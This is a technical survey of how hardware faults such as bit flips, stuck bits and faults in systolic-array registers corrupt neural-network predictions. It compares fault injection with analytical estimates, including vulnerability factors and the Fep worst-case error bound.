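# Estimating the fault sensitivity of neural networks from their structure

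## Hardware faults in neural networks and the estimates that replace injection

The fault sensitivity of a neural network is how much its predictions change when the hardware running it malfunctions. Networks now run in cars, aircraft and medical devices, whose chips can corrupt a number during a calculation without any warning. Most such errors are harmless, but a few change the network's answer and can, for example, make a car's detector miss a pedestrian. To prevent this, engineers need to know where in the network the harmful errors can arise, because duplicating or triplicating the whole network takes too much memory and time.

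The usual way to measure a network's sensitivity to faults is fault injection, which means corrupting a value on purpose, running the network, checking the output, and repeating this very many times. The alternative is to calculate the sensitivity. A trained network is a fixed chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so its weights and connections determine how far an error in one place can travel. Calculation methods vary a lot in how much of the sensitivity they can recover in practice.

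### A network as a chain of weighted sums

In a feed-forward network, data flow one way, from the input through a series of layers to the output. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$:

$$N_i^{l} = \varphi\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}^{l}\, N_j^{l-1} + b_i^{l}\Big)$$

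Here $W$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the bias and $\varphi$ for the activation function. A very common activation function is ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's output is called its activation. Training fixes the weights and biases, and each later prediction is a single pass through the layers with those values. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the difference between that logit and the logit of another class.

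In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. A convolution layer instead slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position. The results form a grid called a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps. VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolution layers, applies each first-layer filter at about 50,000 positions on a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels. An error in one of that filter's weights therefore spreads over a whole feature map, while an error in one activation starts at a single point.

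### Where faults come from

In *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, Ahmadilivani (2025) sorts hardware faults by how long they last. Transient faults appear briefly, permanent faults stay until somebody repairs or bypasses the part, and intermittent faults come and go, often as a component begins to wear out.

The best-known transient fault is a particle strike. A neutron or an alpha particle deposits charge in a transistor, and if the charge exceeds a threshold, the stored bit flips without damage to the device. About 14 neutrons capable of this cross each square centimetre per hour at ground level, and the flux is 228 times as high at an altitude of 10 km. Shrinking transistors has increased the error rate. Ahmadilivani cites a six- to sevenfold rise for static memory between the 130 nm and 22 nm manufacturing processes.

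Low voltage can also cause faults. Designers lower a chip's supply voltage to save energy, but some memory cells then lose their contents. *SPINE* (2026), which describes an injection tool for networks with low-precision weights, mentions this problem alongside radiation. Low voltage also slows circuits, which can cause timing errors. If a sum reaches its register after the clock has ticked, the register stores an old or half-finished value.

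Permanent faults include manufacturing defects and worn-out transistors that leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. A flipped bit in a stored weight falls between a permanent and a transient fault. The memory cell still works, but every prediction uses the wrong weight until the program reloads it, and more flips can accumulate in the meantime. *SPINE* models this accumulation and notes that earlier injection studies mostly looked at faults in isolation.

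Error-correcting memory deals with part of the problem. It stores a few check bits alongside each word of data, and the hardware uses them to repair a flipped bit when it reads the word. Most on-chip memory in graphics processors has this protection, according to Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, though it reduces speed and uses more power. But check bits protect only stored data. If an adder produces a wrong sum, the memory stores that sum with check bits that match it. The small registers between the stages of an arithmetic pipeline are also exposed, and *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) injects faults into these registers in a common type of 8-bit accelerator. *Resilience of deep learning applications*, a review by Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2024), covers an NVIDIA case study on an object detector for cars.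 According to the review, error correction made the system more reliable, but the study judged it insufficient and recommended periodic hardware tests as well.

### Masking

Many errors disappear before they reach the prediction. If a fault raises a neuron's weighted sum from −3 to −1, ReLU still outputs zero, and the next layer receives the same input as before. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a feature map, discards a corrupted value whenever a neighbour is larger. An error that passes through all the layers can change the prediction only if it is large enough to close the margin, the gap between the top two logits. If those logits are 9 and 4, an error that narrows the gap by 3 does not change the prediction.

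Many hardware faults in neural networks are harmless. In six small and medium-sized image classifiers, Ahmadilivani classed between 66.63% and 99.42% of the faults injected into neuron outputs as harmless, depending on the layer. Bolchini and colleagues describe a study of networks on reprogrammable chips in which only about 30% of the weights could alter the network's behaviour when corrupted, and about 14% could lower its accuracy.

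Hardware also masks faults. A flipped bit has no effect if the program overwrites it before reading it, or never reads it. A network's weights and connections contain no information about which flipped bits are masked this way.

### One injection run, and 295 million of them

An injection experiment begins with a fault-free "golden" run, whose output serves as the reference. The experimenter then flips a bit at a chosen place, runs the network on the same input and compares the two outputs. If they match, the network has masked the fault. If the run finishes with a different output and no warning, the result is a silent data corruption, the outcome that worries safety engineers most. A run can also crash or hang. Some researchers subdivide silent corruptions, counting a fault as safe if the confidence in the top class drops by less than 5%. After each run, the experimenter restores the original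 value before injecting the next fault.

The time and money that fault injection takes depend on where the faults are injected. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021), in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*, compare four methods: injecting faults into a software model of the network, injecting them into a simulated circuit, injecting them into a real chip, and exposing the chip to a particle beam. Software injection is cheap and quick but only moderately faithful to real faults. Circuit simulation represents the hardware much more closely, but it is so slow that one prediction by a seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes. Most researchers choose software for its speed and, according to *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), pay little attention to the resulting inaccuracy.

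Even in software, injecting every possible fault is impractical for a network of ordinary size. The convolution layers of VGG-11 contain 9,217,728 weights. At 32 bits each, they have 294,967,296 possible single-bit faults, and each fault needs its own run. At an optimistic one millisecond per run, testing them all would take about 82 hours on a single image and more than nine years on a thousand images. These figures exclude faults in the fully connected layers and the activations, as well as every combination of two or more faults.

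Instead of injecting every possible fault, researchers inject a random sample of a statistically justified size. The number of injections can still be large. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) puts one typical injection task on a 16-bit VGG-11 at 3.2 million runs. Sampling also gives less detail. A few thousand injections can give a good estimate of a layer's average sensitivity, but they provide almost no information about each of its million weights, and protecting individual weights or feature maps requires that finer detail.

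### What an estimate may use

Estimates that replace injection differ in how much information they take from the network. Those that use the least need only the weights and layer sizes. They calculate how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiply these factors together up to the output. Because no image passes through the network, the result holds for all inputs, including ones that would never occur, which makes it pessimistic.

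Estimates can also use fault-free runs on sample images, which show how large the activations are and which neurons ReLU has set to zero. Ahmadilivani describes estimates that score a feature map by its largest value, its range or its average magnitude over a set of images. They are the fastest analytical methods in that survey and the least accurate when checked against fault injection.

Gradients provide more information. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an internal value changes slightly, and the backward pass used in training computes gradients for all weights and activations at once. A related technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, also works backwards and divides the output score among the neurons that contributed to it. However, gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and one flipped bit can change a number enormously, so a gradient may not predict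 the effect of a bit flip.

A more involved approach is to run the network with an error added. DeepVigor, a method developed by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, searches for the smallest change in a neuron's output that alters the prediction. It can then judge each possible bit flip by comparing the resulting change with that threshold, without running the network again. The search takes an average of 9.1 runs per neuron, whereas flipping each bit of a 32-bit value in turn takes 32.

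Finally, an estimate can be based on a limited number of real injections. Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Ahmadilivani, injected faults into randomly selected parameters and measured the loss of accuracy. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the vulnerability of the remaining parameters from features such as their size, gradient and layer.

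In the strict sense, "without simulation" covers analytical methods, which estimate sensitivity from weights, fault-free runs and gradients and never run the network with errors added. DeepVigor is semi-analytical because it derives the effect of bit flips mathematically but finds its thresholds by running the network with errors added. The random forest is a hybrid because its training data comes from real injections.

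Published work applies the label "analytical" more loosely than this. The survey by Ahmadilivani defines analytical methods as those that do not use injection, yet it includes one that inspects the logits for signs of a critical fault, which requires faulty outputs. Bolchini and colleagues call SERN an "analytical model" in their text but list it under simulation in their table, presumably because its developers checked it by injection. Hardly any method would count as analytical by that standard, because all the analytical papers in Ahmadilivani's survey used injection for checking. It makes more sense to base the label on how a method produces its estimate.

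### Bounds, rankings and probabilities

The output of an estimate can be a worst-case bound, a ranking or a probability, and people make different decisions with each.

A bound guarantees a limit on how much a fault can change the network's output. Suppose an error of a given size in some neuron can move no logit by more than 2. If the margin on an input is greater than 4, the prediction on that input is safe, because the top logit can fall by at most 2 and a rival can rise by at most 2. For such inputs, an engineer can leave the neuron unprotected against that error. A large bound is far less useful because it may overestimate the effect of a harmless fault.

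A ranking orders components by sensitivity. It is useful to someone who can duplicate only a tenth of the feature maps and must choose which ones. It can't be used to determine whether a tenth is enough, because the order could be the same whether 30% of faults in the most sensitive feature map ruined the prediction or only one in a million did.

Safety calculations need a probability. Engineers express failure rates in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation, and they add up the contributions of the parts:

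$$\text{FIT} = \sum_{\text{parts}} (\text{raw FIT per bit}) \times (\text{number of bits}) \times (\text{probability that a fault does harm})$$

A memory of one million bits with a raw rate of 0.0001 FIT per bit suffers faults at a rate of 100 FIT. If 2% of those faults change the prediction, the memory contributes 2 FIT to the total. Sorting the probabilities ranks the components with no further work. Sorting the bounds is riskier, because a component may have a severe worst case that almost never occurs.

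### The vulnerability factor

The last term in that sum is the vulnerability factor, the probability that a fault in a given component changes the prediction. A neuron's factor is the fraction of possible bit flips in its output, across all test images, that would change the predicted class. With 100 test images, a neuron with a 32-bit output has 3,200 possible flips, so if 48 of them change the prediction, its factor is 1.5%. Layers and individual bit positions have factors of the same kind.

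The idea of replacing injection with calculation comes from processor design and predates its use on neural networks. The architectural vulnerability factor of a hardware structure, such as a cache or a set of registers, is the probability that a flipped bit in it produces a visible error in the program's output. Yang and colleagues recount that engineers first used this factor for ordinary processors and later for graphics processors. Engineers measure it by injection or calculate it by ACE ("architecturally correct execution") analysis, which works out which bits the program needs for a correct result, and for how long. A flipped bit in a branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instruction comes next, slows the program slightly but never alters the result, so ACE analysis can assign the predictor a factor of zero without any injection.

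The architectural factor considers faults in every bit of the structure, used or unused, and counts crashes and time-outs as failures. The factor for a network usually considers faults only in values that the program is certain to use, and counts only changed predictions.

Yang and colleagues measured the vulnerability of eleven general programs for graphics processors, from image processing to physics simulation, at both the hardware and the software level. The two levels disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 pairs (42%). The hardware-level measurements took 1,258 machine-days and the software-level ones took 10, which explains why people keep measuring at the software level. The share of disagreements may well be different for modern neural networks, which the experiments did not include. Still, close agreement with software-level injection shows only that an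 estimate captures masking inside the network, and leaves open whether it captures masking in the hardware.

### How rarely researchers use analytical methods

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) found that most published work relies on fault injection. Ahmadilivani's thesis reports that of 139 papers published from 2017 to 2022, 11 used analytical methods and 3 used hybrid ones, about 10% together. Five of the analytical papers relied on relevance propagation and four on gradients. Ahmadilivani rates the accuracy of analytical methods as low to moderate and that of injection as moderate to high, and notes that the analytical methods were all used to find critical neurons and none could express a network's reliability in a standard metric. DeepVigor was developed in response to that gap.

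The more recent review by Bolchini and colleagues covers work from January 2019 to March 2024. Its table classifies 76 technical papers, of which 55 analyse resilience, and marks only one of those 55 (under 2%) as analytical. This low share does not establish a decline in analytical work, because the review counts the SERN model as simulation and excludes studies that deal only with weights in memories that error correction typically protects. Faults in stored weights are the kind that a calculation from weights handles most naturally.

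*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), an injection study of a network built into a particle-physics experiment, still cites the older 139-paper review to describe the field. It includes the review's finding that researchers have neglected crashes, hangs and the control circuits of accelerators, which control where and when data moves. Analytical methods that use only the network do not cover these circuits either, because a network's weights are the same whatever chip it runs on.

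## Turning a hardware fault into a numerical error

To calculate whether a fault changes a prediction, an engineer first has to work out which number in the network goes wrong, by how much, and which neurons receive it. The size of the error depends mainly on the number format, while the neurons it reaches depend on the network's connections and on how the chip divides up the work.

### The same value in two formats

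A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number $E$, and 23 mantissa bits that encode a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+m)$$

For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, $E$ is 126 (01111110 in binary) and $m$ is 0. A flip in the top exponent bit adds 128 to $E$, which multiplies the number by $2^{128}$. A flip in the lowest exponent bit adds 1 to $E$, which doubles the number. The six exponent bits between them are 1, so a flip in any of them shrinks the number towards zero, and the error stays below 0.5.

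An 8-bit integer format represents a value as a whole number from −128 to 127 times a fixed step. With a step of 1/64, the value 0.5 is stored as 32, or 00100000. The top bit contributes −128 when set, so flipping it gives −96 steps, or −1.5, which is a larger change than any other single flip would cause.

| Format | Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
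| 32-bit floating point | lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | sign bit | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/64 | top bit | −1.5 | −2 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/64 | second bit | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/64 | lowest bit | about 0.516 | about 0.016 |

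The top exponent bit is 0 in every floating-point number smaller than 2 in magnitude, including nearly all trained weights. Flipping this one bit of the 32 can therefore make an ordinary weight enormous. If the weight lies between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or the code for "not a number". Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight with the step above changes it by at most 2.

The number format can matter more than the position of the fault in the network. Suppose a faulty weight of 10³⁸ multiplies an activation of 0.01. The neuron's sum is then wrong by 10³⁶, and later weights of normal size will not shrink that error below a margin of 5. ReLU removes the error if it is negative, but a positive error is likely to ruin the prediction from almost any layer. An error of 2 might grow or shrink on the way to the output, so its position matters a great deal.

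Experiments support the arithmetic: *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) found that bits stuck in the exponent reduced accuracy the most. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a tensor core, the matrix-multiplication unit of a graphics processor. Exponent faults produced errors as large as 10³⁸. Errors were much smaller in a version of the unit that used posits, an alternative format whose exponent takes up a variable number of bits. However, in the most detailed simulation, 76% of faults reached the output of the posit version, compared with 64% for the original. Because a format can make errors smaller but more frequent, counting wrong results without measuring the size of the errors can favour the wrong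 format.

Unlike a flipped bit, a stuck bit has no effect when the stored value already has that bit, so the same defect can corrupt one weight and leave the next one correct. *FLARE* (2026), a method for locating faulty multipliers, models a stuck bit in an integer weight as adding or subtracting a power of two, or zero if the bit already matches.

### Which neurons the error reaches

If a weight is wrong by $\delta$, every sum that uses it is wrong by $\delta \times x$, where $x$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. A faulty filter weight multiplies a different activation at each position, so the error varies across the feature map and is zero wherever the activation is zero.

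An activation that is wrong by $\delta$ changes each sum in the next layer by $\delta \times W$, where $W$ is the connecting weight. In a fully connected layer, the error reaches every neuron with a nonzero weight for that input. In a convolution layer with 3 × 3 filters that move one position at a time, it reaches nine positions in each feature map, or 576 neurons if the layer has 64 maps. A fault in a single multiplication corrupts only one neuron's sum, but the error then spreads through the following layer like that of any other wrong activation.

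These rules assume that a wrong weight is wrong everywhere the network uses it. That is true when a bit flips in main memory, but a chip computes with copies of the weights that it holds briefly in registers. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a register that supplies a weight to four calculations before the chip overwrites it. A flip in that register can corrupt at most four outputs, while injecting the error into the weight in software corrupts the whole feature map.

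### How the chip changes the pattern

Many accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running sum and pass data to their neighbours. A compiler rewrites each convolution as a matrix multiplication, then cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the grid.

In a weight-stationary array, each element holds one weight while activations flow from left to right and partial sums flow down the columns. Each column calculates the output of one filter. For a layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each, an 8 × 8 array processes eight weights from each of eight filters at a time. If one element has a stuck bit in its weight register, eight of the 64 filters pass through its column, and 72 weights from each of those filters pass through the faulty register. A single stuck bit can therefore damage 576 weights across eight feature maps,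 even though nothing in the network's own connections links those maps. It can do similar damage in every later layer that uses the same element.

*Algorithmic Strategies* also covers faults in the links between elements, which corrupt the data passed to the right or downwards. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2020) presents an early analytical model of the probability that an array with one faulty multiplier still gives an error-free output. The fault has no effect if the layer is too small to use that multiplier or if the weight already has the stuck value at the faulty bit. Otherwise, the activation function or the rounding of the result may remove the error. An engineer can check the first two conditions from the weights and the mapping alone, without running the network.

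In an output-stationary array, each element keeps the running sum of one output, while both weights and activations move. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated an 8 × 8 array of this type in which weights travel from left to right. Faults in the weight registers of the first columns were more likely to corrupt the layer's output, because the wrong weight passed through more elements and had more chances to be multiplied by a nonzero activation.

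The same elements have control bits, which have no counterpart in the network. One signals that new data has arrived, and if a fault clears it, the element skips an addition. Another makes the element take over the sum of its neighbour above, which should happen only while the array loads or empties. If a fault sets this bit during a calculation, the wrong signal travels down the column and corrupts every element below, so faults in the upper rows do more harm.

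### Origination and propagation

A component's contribution to the failures of a network depends on how often faults arise in it as well as on how harmful they are. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, write this for a feature map as a product:

$$V_{\text{map}} = P(\text{a fault originates in the map}) \times P(\text{the resulting error changes the prediction})$$

The second term is the vulnerability factor. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate the first term as the map's share of all the multiplications in the network. They assume that the memory has error correction, so that most errors start in the arithmetic, and that a faulty multiplication corrupts one neuron.

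In VGG-11, for example, a first-layer feature map takes 27 multiplications at each of 50,176 positions, or about 1.35 million. A second-layer map has a quarter as many positions but takes 576 multiplications at each, or about 7.2 million. If faults strike multiplications at random, they hit a given second-layer map 5.3 times as often as a given first-layer map, so the first-layer map would need a vulnerability factor 5.3 times as high to contribute equally to the failure rate.

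If faults occur in unprotected memory, a layer's exposure depends on how many bits it stores and for how long, so its multiplication count is the wrong proxy. The last convolution layer of VGG-11 holds 26% of the convolution weights but performs only 6% of the convolution multiplications. Random flips in stored weights would hit it about four times as often as we would estimate from its multiplication count.

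Even with protected memory, the registers can upset the proxy. Tyagi and colleagues picture the hardware as a table with a row for each register and a column for each clock cycle. A transient fault is a pin dropped on one cell. The probability that it hits a particular variable, such as one weight, is the fraction of cells that the variable occupies. If all registers are equally prone to faults, this is

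$$p = \frac{\text{multiplications in the layer}}{\text{multiplications in the network}} \times \frac{\text{registers of this type}}{\text{all registers}} \times \frac{1}{\text{variables of this type in the layer}}$$

A layer's share of the multiplications is used as an estimate of its share of the running time. In the array that Tyagi and colleagues tested, 30.56% of the registers hold weights. If a layer does a tenth of the multiplications and has 1,000 weights, the probability that a fault affects a given weight is 0.1 × 0.3056 / 1,000, or about 0.003%. With 100,000 weights, it would be a hundred times lower because each weight would spend less time in a register. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolution layer is about 60 times as likely to suffer a fault as one in the twelfth. Most injection tools instead choose all weights and activations with equal probability.

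Tyagi and colleagues checked the formula against register-level injection, which flips bits in a detailed simulation of the circuit. They injected every possible fault, 2.6 billion in all, into a small artificial layer, and random samples of faults into layers of real networks. The calculated and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998, which is very strong evidence for the origination half of the product on a regular array. The formula does not give the propagation half, so they still inject faults to estimate it.

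It also shows where counting multiplications fails. Running time is proportional to the number of multiplications only if the array is busy. Fully connected layers used 74% of the hardware on average, and the calculated probabilities there were off by 6.4%. Average use across whole networks was much lower, at 26% for CifarNet, a small image classifier, and 37% for ResNet-18, a larger one. Assuming full use made the estimated accuracy under faults too low by 4.3% and 6.4%, respectively. Using the measured values reduced these errors to 0.7% and 1.6%, but measuring use required a hardware simulation. The formula also assumes that every variable of one type is reused equally, which is false for networks that process irregular graphs or clouds of 3D points. Control registers perform no multiplications, so the count gives them a probability of zero.

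### Injection into the network and into the chip

Several studies have injected faults at both the software and register levels, and the results differ greatly between the two. Tonetto and colleagues compared them on ten image classifiers with 8-bit numbers, using nearly 42 million faults. Injection into the software variables changed the prediction in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% for register-level injection in the array.

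Dividing every network-level result by five wouldn't correct this, because the gap between the software and hardware figures varies by network. For GoogLeNet the software figure was 1.6 times the hardware figure (0.97% against 0.61%), while for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, it was 11 times as high (9.95% against 0.91%). The ranking also changed, as DeiT-T looked almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software but slightly less vulnerable on the array.

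Network-level injection exaggerates the harm from faults in data but misses the harm from faults in global control, which explains why Tyagi and colleagues appear to contradict Tonetto and colleagues. Tyagi and colleagues put the accuracy loss of AlexNet under a fault at 0.7% with standard software injection and 11.4% with their hardware-based method. Most of the gap comes from global control registers, which direct the flow of data through the whole chip. A fault there usually crashes the accelerator, which they count as zero accuracy. When they left these registers out, the hardware-based estimate of the loss fell slightly below the software one, because a corrupted register affects fewer neurons than a corrupted software weight. Tonetto and colleagues injected faults only inside the processing elements, so their figures exclude global control faults.

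The type of register also matters. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, published in December 2025, reports the effects of flipping bits in the pipeline registers of an 8-bit weight-stationary accelerator. Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the predicted class. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the sums at the bottom of each column, changed it in up to about 25% of runs for a three-layer fully connected network that reads handwritten digits. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the maximum was about 2.5% on the same digits and 30% on colour photographs. The paper attributes LeNet's higher rate on the photographs to its lower accuracy on them (70.8% against 98.6%), which leaves smaller margins. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the images and the trained weights, so it can't isolate the cause.

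The paper gives two reasons why accumulators are so sensitive: they hold a wide range of values, and they keep a sum for a long time. The range matters because the next step in the pipeline shifts the 32-bit sum to the right, rounds it and clips it to 8 bits. Suppose the shift is eight places. A flip in one of the lowest eight bits then changes the result by at most half a step, which rounding often removes. Half of all accumulator flips hit the top 16 bits and change the result by at least 256 steps, more than the whole 8-bit range, so clipping leaves the output at −128 or 127. In an 8-bit activation, only a quarter of random flips change the value by 64 steps or more. A network-level model that flips bits in 8-bit activations would therefore underestimate how often large errors occur on this chip.

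Two comparisons from the Politecnico di Torino covered persistent faults. In one of them, *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (2025), Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues ran 14 image classifiers on a reprogrammable chip and flipped bits in the memory that defines its circuits. They injected 5,000 faults per network and tested each fault on 500 images.

| Effect on the 500 images | Chip faults | Weight flips in software | Activation faults in software |
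|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence changes | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% misclassified | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% misclassified | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Most chip faults had no effect, but about 90% of those that did caused misclassifications, compared with only a quarter of the activation faults that had any effect. Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection tends to underestimate the overall impact of faults. Their table supports this only for the severity of faults that have an effect, since weight flips caused misclassifications about four times as often as chip faults did. The comparison is also uneven because many bits in the chip's configuration memory control nothing, and the chip used 8-bit integers while the software used 32-bit floating point. The 25%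 of weight flips with a strong effect is surprisingly high, given that only one bit in 32 makes a small weight enormous. The most useful finding may be that the mix of outcomes was similar for all 14 networks on the chip but varied widely in software. For chip faults, the network's structure seems to explain little of the difference in outcomes.

The other Torino study, *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, simulated stuck bits in a graphics processor by altering the program's instructions. Bit flips in single weights changed predictions in at most 10% of cases, while stuck bits changed them in up to 31% and caused crashes in up to 47.5%. Most crashes happened because a corrupted register sent the program to an illegal memory address. Some of the difference between the two kinds of fault arises because a stuck bit is permanent and affects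 every instruction that uses the faulty part, whereas a flip corrupts only one weight. The study also ranked three software protections and got a different order at each level of abstraction. That finding is more reliable than the individual rankings, because the paper's results section and conclusion disagree about which protection works best at each level for MobileNetV2.

A model that ignores the chip therefore leaves out hardware masking, the limited reuse of each register, and the patterns that the mapping creates, as well as control faults and the crashes they cause. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* cites a review that makes the same point about control-flow failures, some of which software injection cannot reveal. Single bit flips also describe timing errors poorly. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi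 and colleagues (2026) trace these errors to slowing transistors. These omissions can make an estimated failure probability too high or too low. They matter less if the goal is only to choose which feature map to protect. However, the studies above mostly compare whole networks and protections, so they don't show how well a ranking of feature maps carries over to a chip.

Hardware-level results also depend on how the hardware is modelled. Ahmadilivani and colleagues assessed the same design of floating-point tensor core with four kinds of model. Its vulnerability was 64.4% in logic simulation, 5.3% in emulation of the circuit, 87% in a simulator of its main blocks and 32.7% in an abstract graph model. Vulnerability here means a wrong result from the matrix multiplication, whether or not any prediction changes. Part of the spread arises because the models contain different numbers of registers.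 Anyone who reports that an estimate agrees with hardware-level injection therefore needs to specify the hardware model.

### Calculating the errors of a systolic array

One way to include the chip without simulating all of it is to calculate what a fault does inside the array and then return to the network. A systolic array is regular enough for this. Taheri (2025), in *Methods for Reliability Assessment and Enhancement of Deep Neural Networks Hardware Accelerators*, describes its work with three recurrence equations:

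$$a(i,j,k) = a(i,j-1,k)$$
$$b(i,j,k) = b(i-1,j,k)$$
$$c(i,j,k) = c(i,j,k-1) + a(i,j-1,k) \times b(i-1,j,k)$$

The first two equations pass the inputs $a$ and $b$ from one element to the next, and the third adds their product to the running sum $c$. Another calculation assigns each point $(i,j,k)$ to a processing element and a clock cycle. To model a fault in a given register at a given time, Taheri changes the value at the matching point and solves the equations from there. The solution shows which outputs are wrong and by how much, and it accounts for the copies of the wrong value that travel to neighbouring elements.

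Taheri then compares the calculated error with DeepVigor's thresholds for the neuron. The run can stop if the error is too small to change the prediction for any test image, or large enough to change it for every one. Only errors between these limits need to be simulated through the rest of the network, so the method is a hybrid of calculation and simulation.

In a test on a 16-bit LeNet-5, Taheri injected 964 random faults into the first layer and tested each on 100 images. The thresholds classified 74,699 of the 96,400 cases (77%) early, all as harmless. The other 21,701 needed a full run, and 361 of those produced a wrong prediction, 0.37% of all cases. Taheri reports an 86% saving in time, but the formula in the thesis gives about 75%. The test does show a saving, but one layer of a very small network is weak evidence about deep ones, where an error may be harder to classify so early.

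Ahmadilivani and colleagues use a similar shortcut to compare array sizes. Instead of simulating the array cycle by cycle, they calculate the error that a register fault leaves in a layer's output, then check whether the prediction changes. They applied this method to an output-stationary array that can switch between 32 × 32, 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 elements. For VGG-19, the smallest array gave the lowest vulnerability in eight of the 16 convolution layers, and the largest in three. The weights and images stayed the same, so these differences come entirely from the mapping. The results also show that no simple rule about array size is enough to predict vulnerability, even though the December 2025 study found that its 32-bit array registers became less sensitive as the array grew.

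The Petri net, an abstract graph model of the tensor core, replaces more of the simulation. Its nodes stand for adders and multipliers, and short injection campaigns on those parts estimate the probability that an error passes through each one. The complete estimate takes about 20 minutes, compared with several hours for exhaustive injection. By the measure that Ahmadilivani and colleagues use, its error was below 4.9% in nine of ten tests and 5.2% in the tenth. This accuracy is relative to the reference simulation used in those tests, and the choice of reference matters a lot because results vary widely between the four hardware models.

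Faster hardware simulation weakens the case for such shortcuts. Tonetto and colleagues send only the tile that contains the fault to the detailed circuit model and run everything else in ordinary software. On average, this is just 6% slower than injecting faults purely in software. Their method still needs a separate run for every fault, so it doesn't reduce the number of faults an engineer has to try.

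## Bounding the output error from weights and layer sizes

A network's weights and layer sizes are enough to bound the output error a fault can cause, without any images, fault-free runs or fault injections. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) derived such a bound in *When Neurons Fail*, which they named forward error propagation (Fep). They were considering neuromorphic chips, where each neuron is a separate circuit that can fail on its own, and wanted to know how many neurons a chip can lose, without retraining, before its output becomes too inaccurate.

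### Crashed and Byzantine neurons

A neuron can fail in two ways in this model. A crashed neuron stops sending, so the next layer receives 0 from it. A Byzantine neuron sends an arbitrary value. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine can send anything to the others. A flipped bit in an activation is a mild Byzantine fault, because a single flip can produce only 8 different wrong values in an 8-bit format, or 32 in a 32-bit format.

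If a neuron can send arbitrarily large values, one Byzantine neuron can ruin the output of any network by sending a number large enough to outweigh all the others. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no connection can carry a value larger than $C$ in magnitude. This limit comes from the charge a connection can carry in a physical circuit, or from the number format in a digital chip. An 8-bit integer gives a small $C$, but 32-bit floating point allows values around 10³⁸, which makes the error bound useless unless the chip clips its activations.

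### Following an error to the output

The network has $L$ hidden layers, and layer $l$ has $N_l$ neurons, of which $f_l$ are faulty. The largest absolute weight on any connection into layer $l$ is $w_m^{(l)}$, with the output counted as layer $L+1$. The Lipschitz constant $K$ is the largest factor by which the activation function can magnify a change in its input. It is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1.

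Suppose all $f_L$ faulty neurons are in the last hidden layer. Each sends a value that is wrong by at most $C$, which the output multiplies by a weight of at most $w_m^{(L+1)}$. The output is therefore wrong by at most $f_L \times C \times w_m^{(L+1)}$.

If the faults are in layer $L-1$, the error passes through layer $L$ before reaching the output. Each healthy neuron in layer $L$ receives $f_{L-1}$ wrong inputs, so its sum is wrong by at most $f_{L-1} \times C \times w_m^{(L)}$ and its activation by at most $K$ times as much. The output adds up the errors of the $N_L - f_L$ healthy neurons, each multiplied by at most $w_m^{(L+1)}$. This count excludes the faulty neurons in layer $L$ because the formula already includes the full error $C$ for each of them.

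Every further step back towards the input adds another factor of this kind. For a layer $k$ that the error passes through, the factor is $G_k = K \, w_m^{(k)} \, (N_k - f_k)$. The total over all layers is

$$\text{Fep} = C \, w_m^{(L+1)} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big( f_l \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} G_k \Big)$$

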